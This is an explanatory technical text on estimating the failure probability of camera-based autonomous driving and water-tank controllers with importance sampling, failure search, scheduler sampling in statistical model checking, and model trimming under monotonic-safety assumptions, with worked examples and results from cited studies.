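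| Sampler | Runs in the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled detection rates | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% detection at every distance | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% detection at every distance | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50% sampler caused the most crashes and gave by far the worst estimates. It makes the detector miss even where a miss does no harm, so each crash includes many unnecessary misses and gets a tiny weight. The learned sampler lowers the detection rate only as the cars approach the distance where failing to brake would cause a crash.

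Even the estimate from the learned sampler is weak evidence of how often a real car would crash. Plain simulation cannot confirm the estimate, which has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. More importantly, the perception error model, like a plain confusion matrix, leaves out errors that persist from one image to the next. If one obstacle in a million is invisible to the detector throughout the approach, the crash probability is about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road, all of which can affect many images in a row.

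The other solution keeps the network and varies the scene. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, did this with OpenPilot, a commercial camera-based driver-assistance system. They placed it on a CARLA highway with five other vehicles and varied the weather and the behaviour of the traffic. Each run lasted up to ten seconds, and they used its shortest time to collision as the guide.

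Their form of splitting starts with 450 random scenarios, discards the safest ones, and replaces them with slightly changed copies of more dangerous ones, which it then simulates. It repeats this until the remaining scenarios reach the failure threshold, a time to collision below 0.1 s. The guide measures the outcome of the whole loop, so it doesn't have to predict the network's errors. But every change requires a new run with rendered images, which Innes and Ramamoorthy consider impractical for slow simulators.

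Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 simulated runs, or once in 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of plain runs. A sampler trained on the failures that splitting found reduced it by a factor of about 100. Plain simulation was more efficient for events more common than one in 1,000. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. At the estimated rate, these contain only about 16 failures, so the value's relative standard error is about 25%. The simulated car had no radar, unlike most cars with OpenPilot, so the real failure rate may be lower.

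Many of the failures occurred in heavy rain or with the sun shining into the camera. In one crash, the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner used this information poorly and accelerated into the car.

Keeping the real network also makes the result depend on the quality of the simulated images. In *RECAST* (2026), an image-based planner's collision results changed with how the simulator drew the other vehicles. A method that steers simulations towards failures may therefore find scenes that the simulator draws badly, so engineers have to examine these failures before attributing them to the car.

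### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for any run that violates the requirement, while adaptive stress testing, a related method, looks for likely failures. Both help engineers find and repair faults, but the fraction of their runs that fail is not the system's failure rate. To estimate that rate, engineers would have to weight each failure by its real probability, as in importance sampling. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it usually covers only part of the space of possible failures.

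*ANTI-CARLA* (2022) generated 100 test cases in each of two simulated towns, varying the clouds, rain, time of day and traffic. A guided sampler found more failures than random sampling. The paper's definition of failure included collisions, running a red light and not completing the route.

Warner and colleagues compared two searches with plain simulation on the truck software. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the position the truck perceives. The noise represents the largest error a safety specification would allow, not the measured error of a particular sensor. None of the 2,000 plain runs produced a collision, which shows with 95% confidence that the collision rate under this noise is below 0.15%.

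In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the noise and is rewarded for causing collisions with noise that is as likely as possible. After 1,000 training runs, the agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, but most of these collisions followed a single pattern, a problem called mode collapse. The second search used a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to produce noise sequences. Only nine of its 300 runs ended in a collision, but these collisions were more varied and far more likely under the noise specification. Avoiding four of the nine would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, so Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner.

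The noise patterns from adaptive stress testing also caused collisions in slightly different situations. All 100 runs ended in a collision when the other vehicle cut in 5 m closer, and so did all 100 runs when it cut in 5 m farther away. Engineers can therefore replay such patterns after changing the planner to check whether the change fixed the fault.

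## Statistical model checking when the model contains unresolved choices

A simulator needs a scheduler before it can generate runs from a model with open choices. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns et al., 2025) notes that many tools pick an available action uniformly at random. Random choice gives an average over the schedulers instead of the minimum. The difference was small in the merged braking model from the first section, but it can grow with the number of choices. Suppose a model has ten successive two-way choices and the car crashes only if all ten go the wrong way. The minimum probability of safety is zero, because one scheduler makes all ten wrong choices. Random choices lead to a crash in one run out of 1,024 on average, so the tool reports a safety probability of about 99.9%.

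Engineers cannot recover the minimum from these runs, because the choices are resolved anew in each run and the runs do not share a scheduler. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) mentions algorithms that remove choices with no effect on the result, after which ordinary simulation is valid. These algorithms do not help with the braking car, because its landing cell can determine whether it stops in time.

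### Lightweight scheduler sampling

To estimate the probability of safety under one scheduler, the simulator must make the same choice whenever a run reaches the same state. It could store the choices in a table, but for a braking model with 330 million states, each scheduler would take 330 MB at one byte per state. Legay and colleagues replace the table with a single integer. Their method, lightweight scheduler sampling, works as follows:

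1. Draw a random integer, which identifies the scheduler.
2. Simulate a run. In every state with several actions, join the integer to the number that encodes the state, and apply a hash function, which turns the joined number into a scrambled but reproducible value. This value determines the action.
3. Draw detections and misses from a separate random number generator, with a new seed for each run.
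4. After N runs, record the proportion that were safe.
5. Repeat the procedure for M schedulers and keep the lowest proportion.

A toy hash function shows how an integer can replace a whole table. The function concatenates the digits of the scheduler's number, the distance and the speed, then takes the remainder after division by 97. If four actions are available, dividing that result by 4 leaves a remainder from 0 to 3, which selects the action.

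| Scheduler | Cell | Joined number | Remainder | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4711 | 80 m, 17 m/s | 47118017 | 73 | Second |
| 4711 | 79 m, 17 m/s | 47117917 | 70 | Third |
| 4712 | 80 m, 17 m/s | 47128017 | 82 | Third |
| 4712 | 79 m, 17 m/s | 47127917 | 79 | Fourth |

Every run under scheduler 4711 that reaches the first cell takes the second action. Legay and colleagues use a large prime instead of 97 and seed a random number generator with the remainder to pick the action. The modes simulator, which D'Argenio and colleagues used in 2025, computes the action directly from the hash. The simulator identifies schedulers by 32-bit integers, which allows about 4.3 billion of them.

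The hash has to include the current state. If the simulator only fixed the seed of the generator that makes the choices, the fifth choice would be the same in every run, whether or not the car had detected the obstacle by then. Some time-limited properties need schedulers that also depend on earlier states, and for these the simulator can hash the whole run so far. The braking requirement has a worst scheduler that depends only on the current state, so engineers can leave the history out of the hash and search a smaller set of schedulers.

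### Why the sampled minimum is optimistic

Even if the engineers could compute the exact probability of safety under each scheduler they draw, the lowest value would exceed the true minimum over all schedulers unless the sample included a worst scheduler. The method therefore overstates worst-case safety until it draws one, whereas a conservative method should err toward understating it.

The error can be large. In 2021, Cleaveland and colleagues applied the method to their braking model, averaging the results of ten searches with ten schedulers each. For a car that starts 160 m from the obstacle at 18 m/s, the estimated minimum safety probability was 0.966. The same search on a version of the model with fewer choices, described in the next section, gave 0.802. Every scheduler of the smaller model also exists in the full one, so the full model's minimum cannot be much above 0.80. The first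 estimate was therefore about 0.16 too high, far more than the permitted estimation error of 0.05.

Even if the sample includes the worst scheduler, estimation noise may make its estimate too high. With 461 runs, there is up to a 10% chance that the estimate exceeds the true value by 0.05 or more.

Noise can also lower the result, because the lowest of many estimates is often too low by chance. If 35,000 schedulers all had a true safety probability of 0.97, the lowest estimate from 461 runs each would be about 0.93. Legay and colleagues point out that the lowest estimate tends to zero as the number of schedulers grows, unless the number of runs per scheduler grows too. This pessimistic error is unrelated to the error from schedulers that the search missed, so engineers cannot rely on the two to cancel out.

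Legay and colleagues derive the number of runs that keeps all M estimates within ε of their true values at once, with confidence 1 − δ:

N = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.01, one scheduler needs 26,492 runs, and 4,000 schedulers need 67,937 runs each. The number of runs per scheduler grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of schedulers. D'Argenio and colleagues also simulate the selected schedulers again with fresh runs, which removes the bias from picking the most extreme estimates. In the example above, the fresh estimate would be close to 0.97.

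Neither correction accounts for schedulers that the search never drew. D'Argenio and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the approach. To bound the error, engineers would need to know how likely they are to draw a worst scheduler, and finding that out is about as hard as the original problem. A single bad scheduler can show that the model violates a requirement, but no finite sample of schedulers can show that the model meets it. The violation may not apply to the real car, since the bad scheduler may combine cells that the car cannot reach one after the other.

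### How many schedulers are enough

The braking model with 11,664 schedulers is deliberately tiny. Four two-way choices and six three-way choices would produce that many. Cleaveland and colleagues could evaluate every scheduler and found a minimum safety probability of 0.986.

Suppose exactly one of the 11,664 schedulers is the worst. The probability of missing it in M draws is (1 − 1/11,664)^M, which falls to 5% after about 35,000 draws. At 461 runs per draw, the search takes about 16 million runs, or 88 million with the correction for many schedulers.

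The single worst scheduler is an assumption made for illustration. Several schedulers often share the minimum, because a choice has no effect in a state that the run never reaches. Engineers may also accept a scheduler that is nearly the worst. The cost depends on the share of schedulers that are bad enough:

| Share of bad schedulers | Draws for 95% confidence | Total at 461 runs each | Total with the correction |
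|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 11,664 | 35,000 | 16 million | 88 million |
| 1 in 4¹⁰ | 3.1 million | 1.4 billion | 11 billion |

The last row applies if a scheduler has to pick one particular transition out of four in each of ten states. Cleaveland and colleagues needed about ten minutes to check ten schedulers on the larger braking model, starting at 160 m and 18 m/s. At that rate, 35,000 schedulers would take 25 days and 3.1 million would take six years, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

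Random sampling is a poor choice for the tiny model. Testing each of the 11,664 schedulers once with 461 runs takes 5.4 million runs, a third of the number above. Random sampling needs more runs because it draws some schedulers repeatedly before it reaches others. Value iteration needs no runs. Random sampling is useful for models too large for either method, but the share of bad schedulers in those models is usually unknown.

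Sampling schedulers can work very well if that share is high. Legay and colleagues drew 4,000 schedulers for each estimate on a model of a wireless network protocol, and their estimates were very close to the exact minimum and maximum probabilities. They also used an early version of the smart sampling described below on a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, in which six tourists try to meet. They estimated two minimum probabilities as 0.496 and 0.745, where the true values were 0.5 and 0.75.

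### Smart sampling

The basic method spends as many runs on a harmless scheduler as on a dangerous one. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues correct this in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) by spending a fixed budget in each round, usually 100,000 runs, and dropping unpromising schedulers. Applied to the tiny braking model, with crashes as the outcome to maximise, the search has three stages:

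1. It tests 317 schedulers with 317 runs each to get a rough estimate of the highest crash probability. Suppose this comes out at 0.014, the correct value.
2. It draws about 1,400 new schedulers, tests each with 72 runs (about 1/0.014), and drops every scheduler that caused no crash.
3. It divides another 100,000 runs among the remaining schedulers, drops the half with the fewest crashes, and repeats this until the estimates are precise enough.

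For the wireless network protocol, this took 1.2 million runs per estimate. The basic method had needed about 270 million.

Smart sampling makes better use of the runs, but it still has to draw a bad scheduler first. In the example, a single worst scheduler has an 11% chance of being among the 1,400 candidates and, if drawn, a 64% chance of causing at least one crash in its 72 runs. It therefore reaches the third stage only about 7% of the time. Rare crashes also require a much larger budget. If the worst scheduler causes a crash once in 10,000 runs, its 317 runs in the first stage have only a 3% chance of including one.

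The guarantee covers the estimate for the last remaining scheduler, but not how far that estimate is from the true minimum. On a set of self-stabilising protocols, where near-optimal schedulers are very rare, the estimates differed from the true values by more than the stated error. The simulator needs only an executable model and does not have to store its states.

The 2014 paper also describes a version that searches for a scheduler whose probability exceeds a fixed limit and stops as soon as it finds one. On another network protocol, where the true maximum probability is 0.86, it found one in half a second for a limit of 0.5 and in 737 seconds for a limit of 0.85. If the search finds no such scheduler, one may still exist.

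In 2025, D'Argenio and colleagues extended the approach to problems with several objectives, such as a high probability of success at a low cost. They compared it with exhaustive model checking, using fewer than 10,000 schedulers per experiment:

| Model | States | Exhaustive checking | Scheduler sampling | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure hunt | 1 million | 6 minutes | 3–12 s | 1.7–2.3 |
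| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 minutes | 6–13 s | 7–19 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | Over an hour | 10–28 s | 44–117 |
| Fruit tree | About 2.7 billion | Over an hour | 3–11 s | Unknown |

An error factor of 1 means the search found the best possible trade-offs, and 2 means its worst result was off by a factor of two. Sampling was fast on all four models, but its running time does not indicate how far its results were from the optimum.

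### Learning which choices are bad

An algorithm can also use the results of earlier runs to find worse schedulers. The smart sampling paper describes a reinforcement-learning method that Henriques and colleagues published in 2012. For the braking car, this method would start with random choices and make those that occur in crashes more likely. After several rounds, it would test the resulting scheduler against the permitted crash probability, and start again if the scheduler passed. Adaptive stress testing, described in the previous section, uses a similar kind of learning to choose the sensor noise, whereas the 2012 method controls only the unresolved choices and leaves detections with their modelled probabilities.

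Such learning can settle on the wrong scheduler. Suppose the first choice is between A and B. If later choices are random, A leads to a crash in 10% of runs and B in 5%. With the worst later choices, A leads to a crash in 12% of runs and B in 50%. An algorithm that judges the first choice from early runs will favour A and may never explore B enough to find the worst case. D'Argenio and colleagues say that the 2012 method does not in general converge to the optimum and succeeds partly because it restarts at random. They also note that repeated tests will eventually give a wrong verdict.

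If the engineers test a learned scheduler with fresh runs and find too many crashes, this shows that the model violates the requirement. Failing to find such a scheduler gives them no bound on the minimum. The algorithm also uses more memory than scheduler sampling because it has to store information about every state and action it tries. D'Argenio and colleagues thought smart sampling was generally much faster on the same network models, but the 2012 paper gave too few details for a proper comparison, so the number of runs saved is not reliably known.

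### Learning the probabilities and bounding both sides

Another group of algorithms does give a lower bound. They treat the MDP's transition probabilities as unknown and learn them in three steps:

1. Simulate runs, choosing the actions, and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Turn the counts into confidence intervals, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of interest, and return to the first step if they are too far apart.

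*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the permitted error equally among the unknown transitions, as Cleaveland and colleagues divided theirs among distance bins. Because the third step accounts for every scheduler, the lower bound is conservative for the model at the chosen confidence level. Researchers call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

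If runs can continue indefinitely, the algorithm must be given either the possible next states or a lower limit, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. Otherwise, a transition that has never occurred might still exist with a tiny probability. If p_min is 0.01, the algorithm can rule out a transition with 95% confidence after 299 uses of the action in which that transition never occurs. If p_min is 0.001, it needs 2,995 uses. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) reserves part of its permitted error for such unseen transitions. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that samples alone cannot in general certify that a system reaches its goal with probability 1, but that a known p_min makes this possible.

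The braking car does not need a known p_min, because its runs have a limited number of steps.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reports that early algorithms of this kind could take longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states. The paper's own algorithm often gave reasonably precise bounds within minutes.

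*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in most of the later work. The algorithms compute new intervals after each batch of runs, use the full permitted error probability each time, and stop when the bounds are narrow enough. This is the same mistake as recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every run, and it invalidates the algorithms' correctness proofs.

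Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value, whatever the sample size. A simpler alternative is to fix the times of the checks in advance and give each one a shrinking share of the permitted error probability, for example 61% for the first check and 0.6% for the tenth. Confidence sequences can be narrower because they account for the data that successive checks share. Combined with a better way of choosing which runs to simulate, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best method.

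These algorithms are less useful for the braking model. They usually store the whole transition graph and must try every relevant action enough times, so the time and memory they need again depend on the size of the model. Once the engineers have a perception table, they know the transition probabilities, which a probabilistic model checker can use directly. The engineers also cannot skip the table and learn from a driving simulator, because the algorithm has to choose the actions, and in the simulator the car's exact position and speed determine which cell it reaches next. The algorithms are better suited to choices that a simulator can set, such as whether another driver changes lanes.

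### Labelled images and simulated runs

Papers on these methods use "data" for both the labelled images needed to build the perception model and the simulated runs needed to analyse the finished model. Cleaveland and colleagues mean the runs when they call scheduler sampling data-hungry.

| | Labelled images | Simulated runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the detection rates | Estimate the probability of safety under each scheduler |
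| Main cost | Recording and labelling | Computing time |
| Amount in the 2021 braking study | 180,500 | About 4,600 per search, at 461 for each of ten schedulers |
| Error that more data reduces | Wrong detection rates | Estimation noise and missed schedulers |

The simulated runs draw detections and misses from the perception table, so the 16 million runs in the example above would require no new images. But if the table overstates the detection rate at 40 m, every run uses the wrong rate, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. More images would correct the rate, but they would not make a bad scheduler more likely to be sampled.

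The chances of error also add up, so if the perception table and the analysis each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the engineers can claim only 90% confidence in the combined result. Using intervals for the detection rates also gives the scheduler more choices, because each rate can lie anywhere within its interval. A shortage of images widens these intervals and can therefore increase the number of simulated runs needed.

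## Removing non-determinism by assuming that some states are safer

Engineers can often tell which landing cell is the worst without calculating anything. If a braking car may end up 79 m or 80 m from the obstacle, at 16.5 or 17 m/s, the worst case is presumably 79 m at 17 m/s. A probabilistic model checker still explores all four possibilities, and scheduler sampling covers the worst one only if it happens to draw it.

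In 2021, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed a way to use this knowledge. Engineers first specify which states they consider at least as safe as which others, an assumption called monotonic safety. A program then compares the open choices in each state and deletes those that lead to safer states, a step called trimming. If the assumption is correct, trimming doesn't change the minimum probability of safety. If the assumption is wrong, the trimmed model may overstate safety.

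Trimming affects only the choice of landing cell, so detections and misses keep their measured probabilities. If only one landing cell remains for each detection result, the trimmed model is a Markov chain.

Trimming saves computation but doesn't make the bound tighter. In the earlier comparison of grid sizes, the worst scheduler always picked the nearest and fastest cell. Trimming keeps exactly those transitions, so the bounds would stay the same.

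### The assumptions for the car and the water tanks

Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the braking car is at least as safe if it is farther from the obstacle at the same speed, or slower at the same distance. It follows that a car that is both farther away and slower is at least as safe as one that is nearer and faster. The assumptions don't determine which car is safer when one is nearer but slower than the other.

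The second case study is the set of water tanks described earlier, none of which may run empty or overflow. The level w in each tank changes as follows:

w(t + 1) = w(t) − outflow + inflow

The controller starts filling a tank when the reported level is below a lower threshold and stops after the level reaches an upper threshold. If several tanks are low, it chooses the one with the lowest reported level. Each run lasts a fixed number of steps.

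The tank simulation adds a random error to the true water level rather than using a neural network. The error varies most when the tank is about half full. With a fixed probability, the reading is instead "empty" or "full", as might happen if a reflection on the water confused a camera. The perception model has 15 outcomes: the 13 whole-number errors from −6 to 6, "empty" and "full". Cleaveland and colleagues estimated the probability of each outcome from 100 readings at each water level.

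The tanks test the method on a system whose controller stores which tank it is filling and whose perception has no memory. In the car, the perception model stores recent images and the controller has no memory. The assumption about safety also differs, because a tank can fail by being too full or too empty. Here the assumption is that moving a level towards the middle of the tank never makes the system less safe.

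One way to find such assumptions is to look at how far a state is from violating the requirement. This suggests the rules for distance and water level, but not the rule for speed, which the braking requirement doesn't mention. Cleaveland and colleagues arrived at the speed rule by noting that a faster car loses more distance in each step.

### Two versions of the assumption

Let s₁ be the state that the engineers consider safer and s₂ the other state. Monotonic safety then means that

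Pr(safe from s₁ under σ) ≥ Pr(safe from s₂ under σ)

for every scheduler σ in a certain set. For probabilistic model checking, the set contains only the minimising schedulers, those that attain the model's minimum probability of safety. For scheduler sampling it contains all schedulers, because the search may draw any of them.

The sampling version of the assumption is much harder to satisfy. For example, on the 1 m grid with a time step of 1 s, a car that brakes at 3.2 m/s² could start at 17–17.5 m/s in either the 80–81 m cell or the 79–80 m cell. A scheduler can send the car from the farther cell to 62–63 m at 14–14.5 m/s, and from the nearer cell to 62–63 m at 13.5–14 m/s. After one step, the car that started nearer is in the same distance cell but going slower, so it may well be the safer of the two under this scheduler, although nothing about the real car has changed. In a large model,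 some schedulers will probably violate the assumption in this way.

### The trimming rules

For probabilistic model checking, the program finds a state with open transitions to both s₁ and s₂ and deletes the one to s₁. It repeats this until no such pair remains. In the grid example, only the transition to the nearest and fastest cell is left of the original four.

For scheduler sampling, the program trims a state only if one of its next states is assumed to be no safer than any of the others. It then keeps the transition to that state and deletes the rest. Deleting only some of the others could make the search less likely to find a bad scheduler. Suppose a state has three possible next states, with safety probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the engineers know only that the second is safer than the first. Before trimming, a random scheduler has a two-in-three chance of choosing a next state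 with a safety probability of 0.6 or less. Deleting the second transition would reduce that chance to one in two.

The difference matters near a controller threshold. Suppose part of a cell leads to hard braking and a landing cell at 79 m and 10 m/s, and the rest leads to light braking and a landing cell at 80 m and 17 m/s. The assumptions don't rank these two landing cells, so a model checker has to follow both, and the sampling rule leaves every choice in that state unchanged.

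### Why trimming one state preserves the minimum

Suppose the program deletes the transition from state s to s₁ and keeps the one to s₂. Under any scheduler, the safe runs either avoid s or pass through it:

Pr(safe) = Pr(safe and never in s) + Pr(reaches s) × Pr(safe from s)

A minimising scheduler of the original model is still available after trimming if it doesn't choose s₁ in state s. If it does choose s₁, we can change that one choice to s₂ and keep the others. The two schedulers behave identically until a run reaches s, so the first two probabilities on the right stay the same. The third cannot rise, because s₂ is no safer than s₁ under this scheduler.

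The new scheduler's probability of safety is therefore no higher than the old one's, which was already the minimum, so the two are equal. The new scheduler is still available in the trimmed model, and removing choices can't lower the minimum, so both models have the same minimum probability of safety.

Suppose a run is safe and avoids s with probability 0.50, and reaches s with probability 0.40. If the run is then safe with probability 0.80 from s₁ and 0.70 from s₂, the total probability of a safe run is 0.82 when the scheduler chooses s₁ and 0.78 when it chooses s₂. A scheduler that minimises this probability therefore chooses s₂.

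The proof by Cleaveland and colleagues relies on several conditions besides monotonic safety:

- Every run is finite, so it cannot return to s. Otherwise the changed choice would also affect later visits.
- The requirement is a safety property, and a run ends when it violates the requirement. A run that reaches s has therefore not failed yet.
- Each open transition leads to one definite state, with no probabilities attached.

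The real car always stops or crashes, but coarse cells can create endless runs in its model. Engineers can make every run end by adding a step counter, but this gives the model more states.

### From one state to the whole model

Cleaveland and colleagues state as a corollary, without proof, that the result also holds when the program trims every state. After the first deletion, however, the program is working on a different model, so the argument also needs the assumption to hold for that model's minimising schedulers.

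The assumption still holds in the trimmed model. Every scheduler of the trimmed model also exists in the original and gives the same probabilities there. Because trimming hasn't changed the minimum probability, a scheduler that attains it in the trimmed model also attains it in the original, where the assumption already applies. The program can therefore delete transitions one after another, as long as each deletion leaves the less safe alternative in place.

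Value iteration leads to the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. For a given detection result, the value of a state is the lowest value among its possible next states. Deleting one of those next states doesn't change this value if another has an equal or lower value. So s₁ can be deleted if the minimum probability of safety from s₁ is at least as high as the minimum from s₂. This argument also works for an interval MDP. To know these minimum probabilities, however, the engineers would have to solve the untrimmed model, which they are trying to avoid.

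Two searches on the same model can return different numbers, so the result for scheduler sampling is about the probabilities of outcomes. If the assumption holds for all schedulers, then for any given value, a search on the trimmed model is at least as likely to return that value or less as a search on the original model with the same number of schedulers. This is first-order stochastic dominance.

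The proof matches each scheduler of the original model with a scheduler of the trimmed model. If the trimmed state had four choices, each trimmed scheduler matches four original ones, which differ only in their choice in that state. Drawing a random scheduler from the original model therefore also gives a random draw from the trimmed model. Each trimmed scheduler is at most as safe as any original scheduler it matches, so the least safe of ten trimmed schedulers is at most as safe as the least safe of the ten original schedulers matched with them.

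This makes the trimmed search conservative only relative to the untrimmed search, and its result can still be above the true minimum. But trimming makes the search much more likely to draw a worst scheduler. In a model with ten states and four choices in each, trimming every state to one choice reduces about a million schedulers to one, leaving only the estimation error.

### When the nearer, faster or emptier state is safer

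Both braking assumptions hold exactly for a car with a single braking level and the same chance of detection at every distance. If a nearer and a farther car start at the same speed and get the same sequence of detections and misses, they brake at the same moments and always travel at the same speed, so the farther car stays farther away. By the same comparison, a slower car never loses more distance than a faster one. Cleaveland and colleagues show that dropping either condition is enough to make one of the assumptions fail.

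The small braking case from the first section violates the assumption that greater distances are safer. The car is safe with probability 0.315 from 13 m but only 0.2955 from 14 m.

If a cell led to both of these states, trimming would keep the one at 13 m and delete the one at 14 m, raising the minimum probability from 0.2955 to 0.315. The detection chance in this example is 1 − d/20. With a flatter curve, 1 − d/40, the probabilities are 0.641 at 13 m and 0.648 at 14 m, so the assumption holds for this pair. Whether a greater distance is safer therefore depends on both the detector and the car.

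**Speed.** In this example, the detection chance is always 0.5. The controller brakes at 10 m/s² if the obstacle is at most 11 m away and at 3 m/s² otherwise. The car starts 20 m from the obstacle, and a collision again occurs at zero distance.

At 9 m/s, the car is 11 m away after one second, whether or not it has detected the obstacle. A detection there stops it in time, and a miss leads to a crash, so it is safe with probability 0.5. At 8 m/s, the car is still 12 m away after one second, where the controller brakes only lightly. If it missed the obstacle in the first image, it can no longer stop in time. If it detected the obstacle, it is now travelling at 5 m/s, and the next image decides how many chances remain:

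| Second image, at 12 m | State one second later | Probability of stopping from there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 m at 2 m/s | 0.875 (three chances) |
| Miss | 7 m at 5 m/s | 0.5 (one chance) |

The slower car is safe with probability 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.344. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the faster car is safer for any detection chance strictly between 0 and 1.

A water tank holds 100 units and loses 3 per step. Its sensor reports "empty" with probability 0.4 and "full" with probability 0.6, whatever the true level. The controller adds 40 units after each "empty" report. The run lasts four steps.

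From a level of 10, the tank runs dry if the controller never fills it (probability 0.1296) and overflows if the controller fills it three or four times (0.1792), so it is safe with probability 0.6912. From a level of 40, it cannot run dry, but it overflows if the controller fills it at least twice, so it is safe with probability only 0.4752. The higher level is closer to the middle but less safe because each filling adds far more water than the tank loses. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the safest level is almost never exactly half full, since inflow and outflow differ and the perception errors are uneven.

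### Run times and safety probabilities

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the braking results with the 300 CARLA test runs from the first section. These runs started at 160 m and 20 m/s and put the probability of safety between 0.90 and 0.96.

They first ran PRISM for this starting state with several widths of distance cell. The trimmed model was faster, and its minimum probability of safety was below the simulated one. They then fixed the cell width and varied the starting state, for both the car and the water tanks. In these tests, trimming gave speed-ups of about tenfold for the car and up to a hundredfold for the tanks, and it hardly changed the safety probabilities.

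Cleaveland and colleagues also built models with the assumptions reversed, so that trimming kept the farthest and slowest landing cells, or the water levels closest to the middle. These models gave very high probabilities of safety. This is good evidence that the assumptions are right overall, but there could still be exceptions in individual states, which could raise the minimum slightly.

For scheduler sampling they used the MODEST toolset. The table gives the lowest safety probability found, averaged over ten searches, and the run time:

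| Start | Untrimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 1 scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m, 14 m/s | 0.991 (171 s) | 0.919 (201 s) | 0.962 (15 s) |
| 130 m, 18 m/s | 0.962 (603 s) | 0.802 (179 s) | 0.831 (11 s) |
| 160 m, 14 m/s | 0.993 (203 s) | 0.919 (250 s) | 0.943 (17 s) |
| 160 m, 18 m/s | 0.966 (608 s) | 0.802 (228 s) | 0.846 (12 s) |

A single scheduler of the trimmed model gave a lower probability than ten schedulers of the untrimmed one, and took between a tenth and a fiftieth of the time. Most of the time saved comes from using fewer schedulers. With ten schedulers each, the trimmed model was slower at 14 m/s but about three times faster at 18 m/s. For the water tanks, the trimmed model also gave lower safety probabilities with a tenth as many schedulers.

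Part of the difference between the results for one and ten trimmed schedulers is noise, because the lowest of ten estimates tends to be too low. If every remaining scheduler had a true safety probability of 0.83, the lowest of ten estimates from 461 runs each would average about 0.80. This would account for the whole difference at 130 m and 18 m/s. At 130 m and 14 m/s, noise accounts for only about a third of the difference, so the trimmed model probably still contains choices that affect safety.

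### Testing the assumptions on small models

To find out how often the assumptions hold, Cleaveland and colleagues built two models small enough to evaluate every scheduler. One, the tiny braking model mentioned earlier, starts at 9 m and has 11,664 schedulers. The other, a single tank with a capacity of 30, has 1,024 schedulers. For each pair of states that trimming had compared, they counted the schedulers under which the state assumed to be safer was at least as safe as the other.

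In the braking model, 15 of the 17 pairs satisfied the assumption under every scheduler. The other two satisfied it under only 50% and 66% of schedulers. Cleaveland and colleagues think these two pairs are close to a controller threshold, as in the speed counterexample.

The tank did worse, with only two of its five pairs obeying the assumption under every scheduler:

| Level assumed safer | Compared with | Schedulers that agree |
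|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 0–5 | 100% |
| 10–15 | 5–10 | 93% |
| 15–20 | 10–15 | 81% |
| 15–20 | 20–25 | 88% |
| 20–25 | 25–30 | 100% |

The assumption is most reliable near the top and bottom of the tank, where one wrong decision can cause a failure. Near the middle, a small difference in level matters less because the level is far from both limits.

Trimming raised the minimum in both models:

| Model | Untrimmed minimum | Trimmed minimum |
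|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Water tank | 0.261 | 0.303 |

Trimming the braking model lowers the highest possible collision probability from 1.4% to 1.0%, so the trimmed model understates it by more than a quarter. The increases in the minimum also prove that the weaker assumption, for minimising schedulers only, is false in both models, because the minimum would have stayed the same if it were true.

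The percentages alone could not have settled this, because a pair can satisfy the assumption under 99% of schedulers and still violate it under the minimising ones, which are the only ones that affect the model checker's result. Conversely, a pair that violates it under half of all schedulers may do no harm if the minimising schedulers are in the other half.

Cleaveland and colleagues call the trimmed models "empirically conservative" because they did not overestimate safety in practice. For the braking car, this means that the trimmed minimum was below the probability of safety in the CARLA runs. The trimmed minimum can still be higher than the untrimmed one, as it was in the small models.

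Both can be true because the untrimmed model is already pessimistic. Its coarse cells allow runs that no real car could make, so the minimum can rise somewhat and still be below the simulated value. From 160 m and 18 m/s, the trimmed model gave a probability of safety of about 0.80 to 0.85, while the simulated car was safe with probability 0.90 to 0.96 from a faster start. If the slower car is at least as safe, these sampling results suggest a gap of at least 0.05 between the trimmed model and the simulation, more than ten times the increase in the small braking model.

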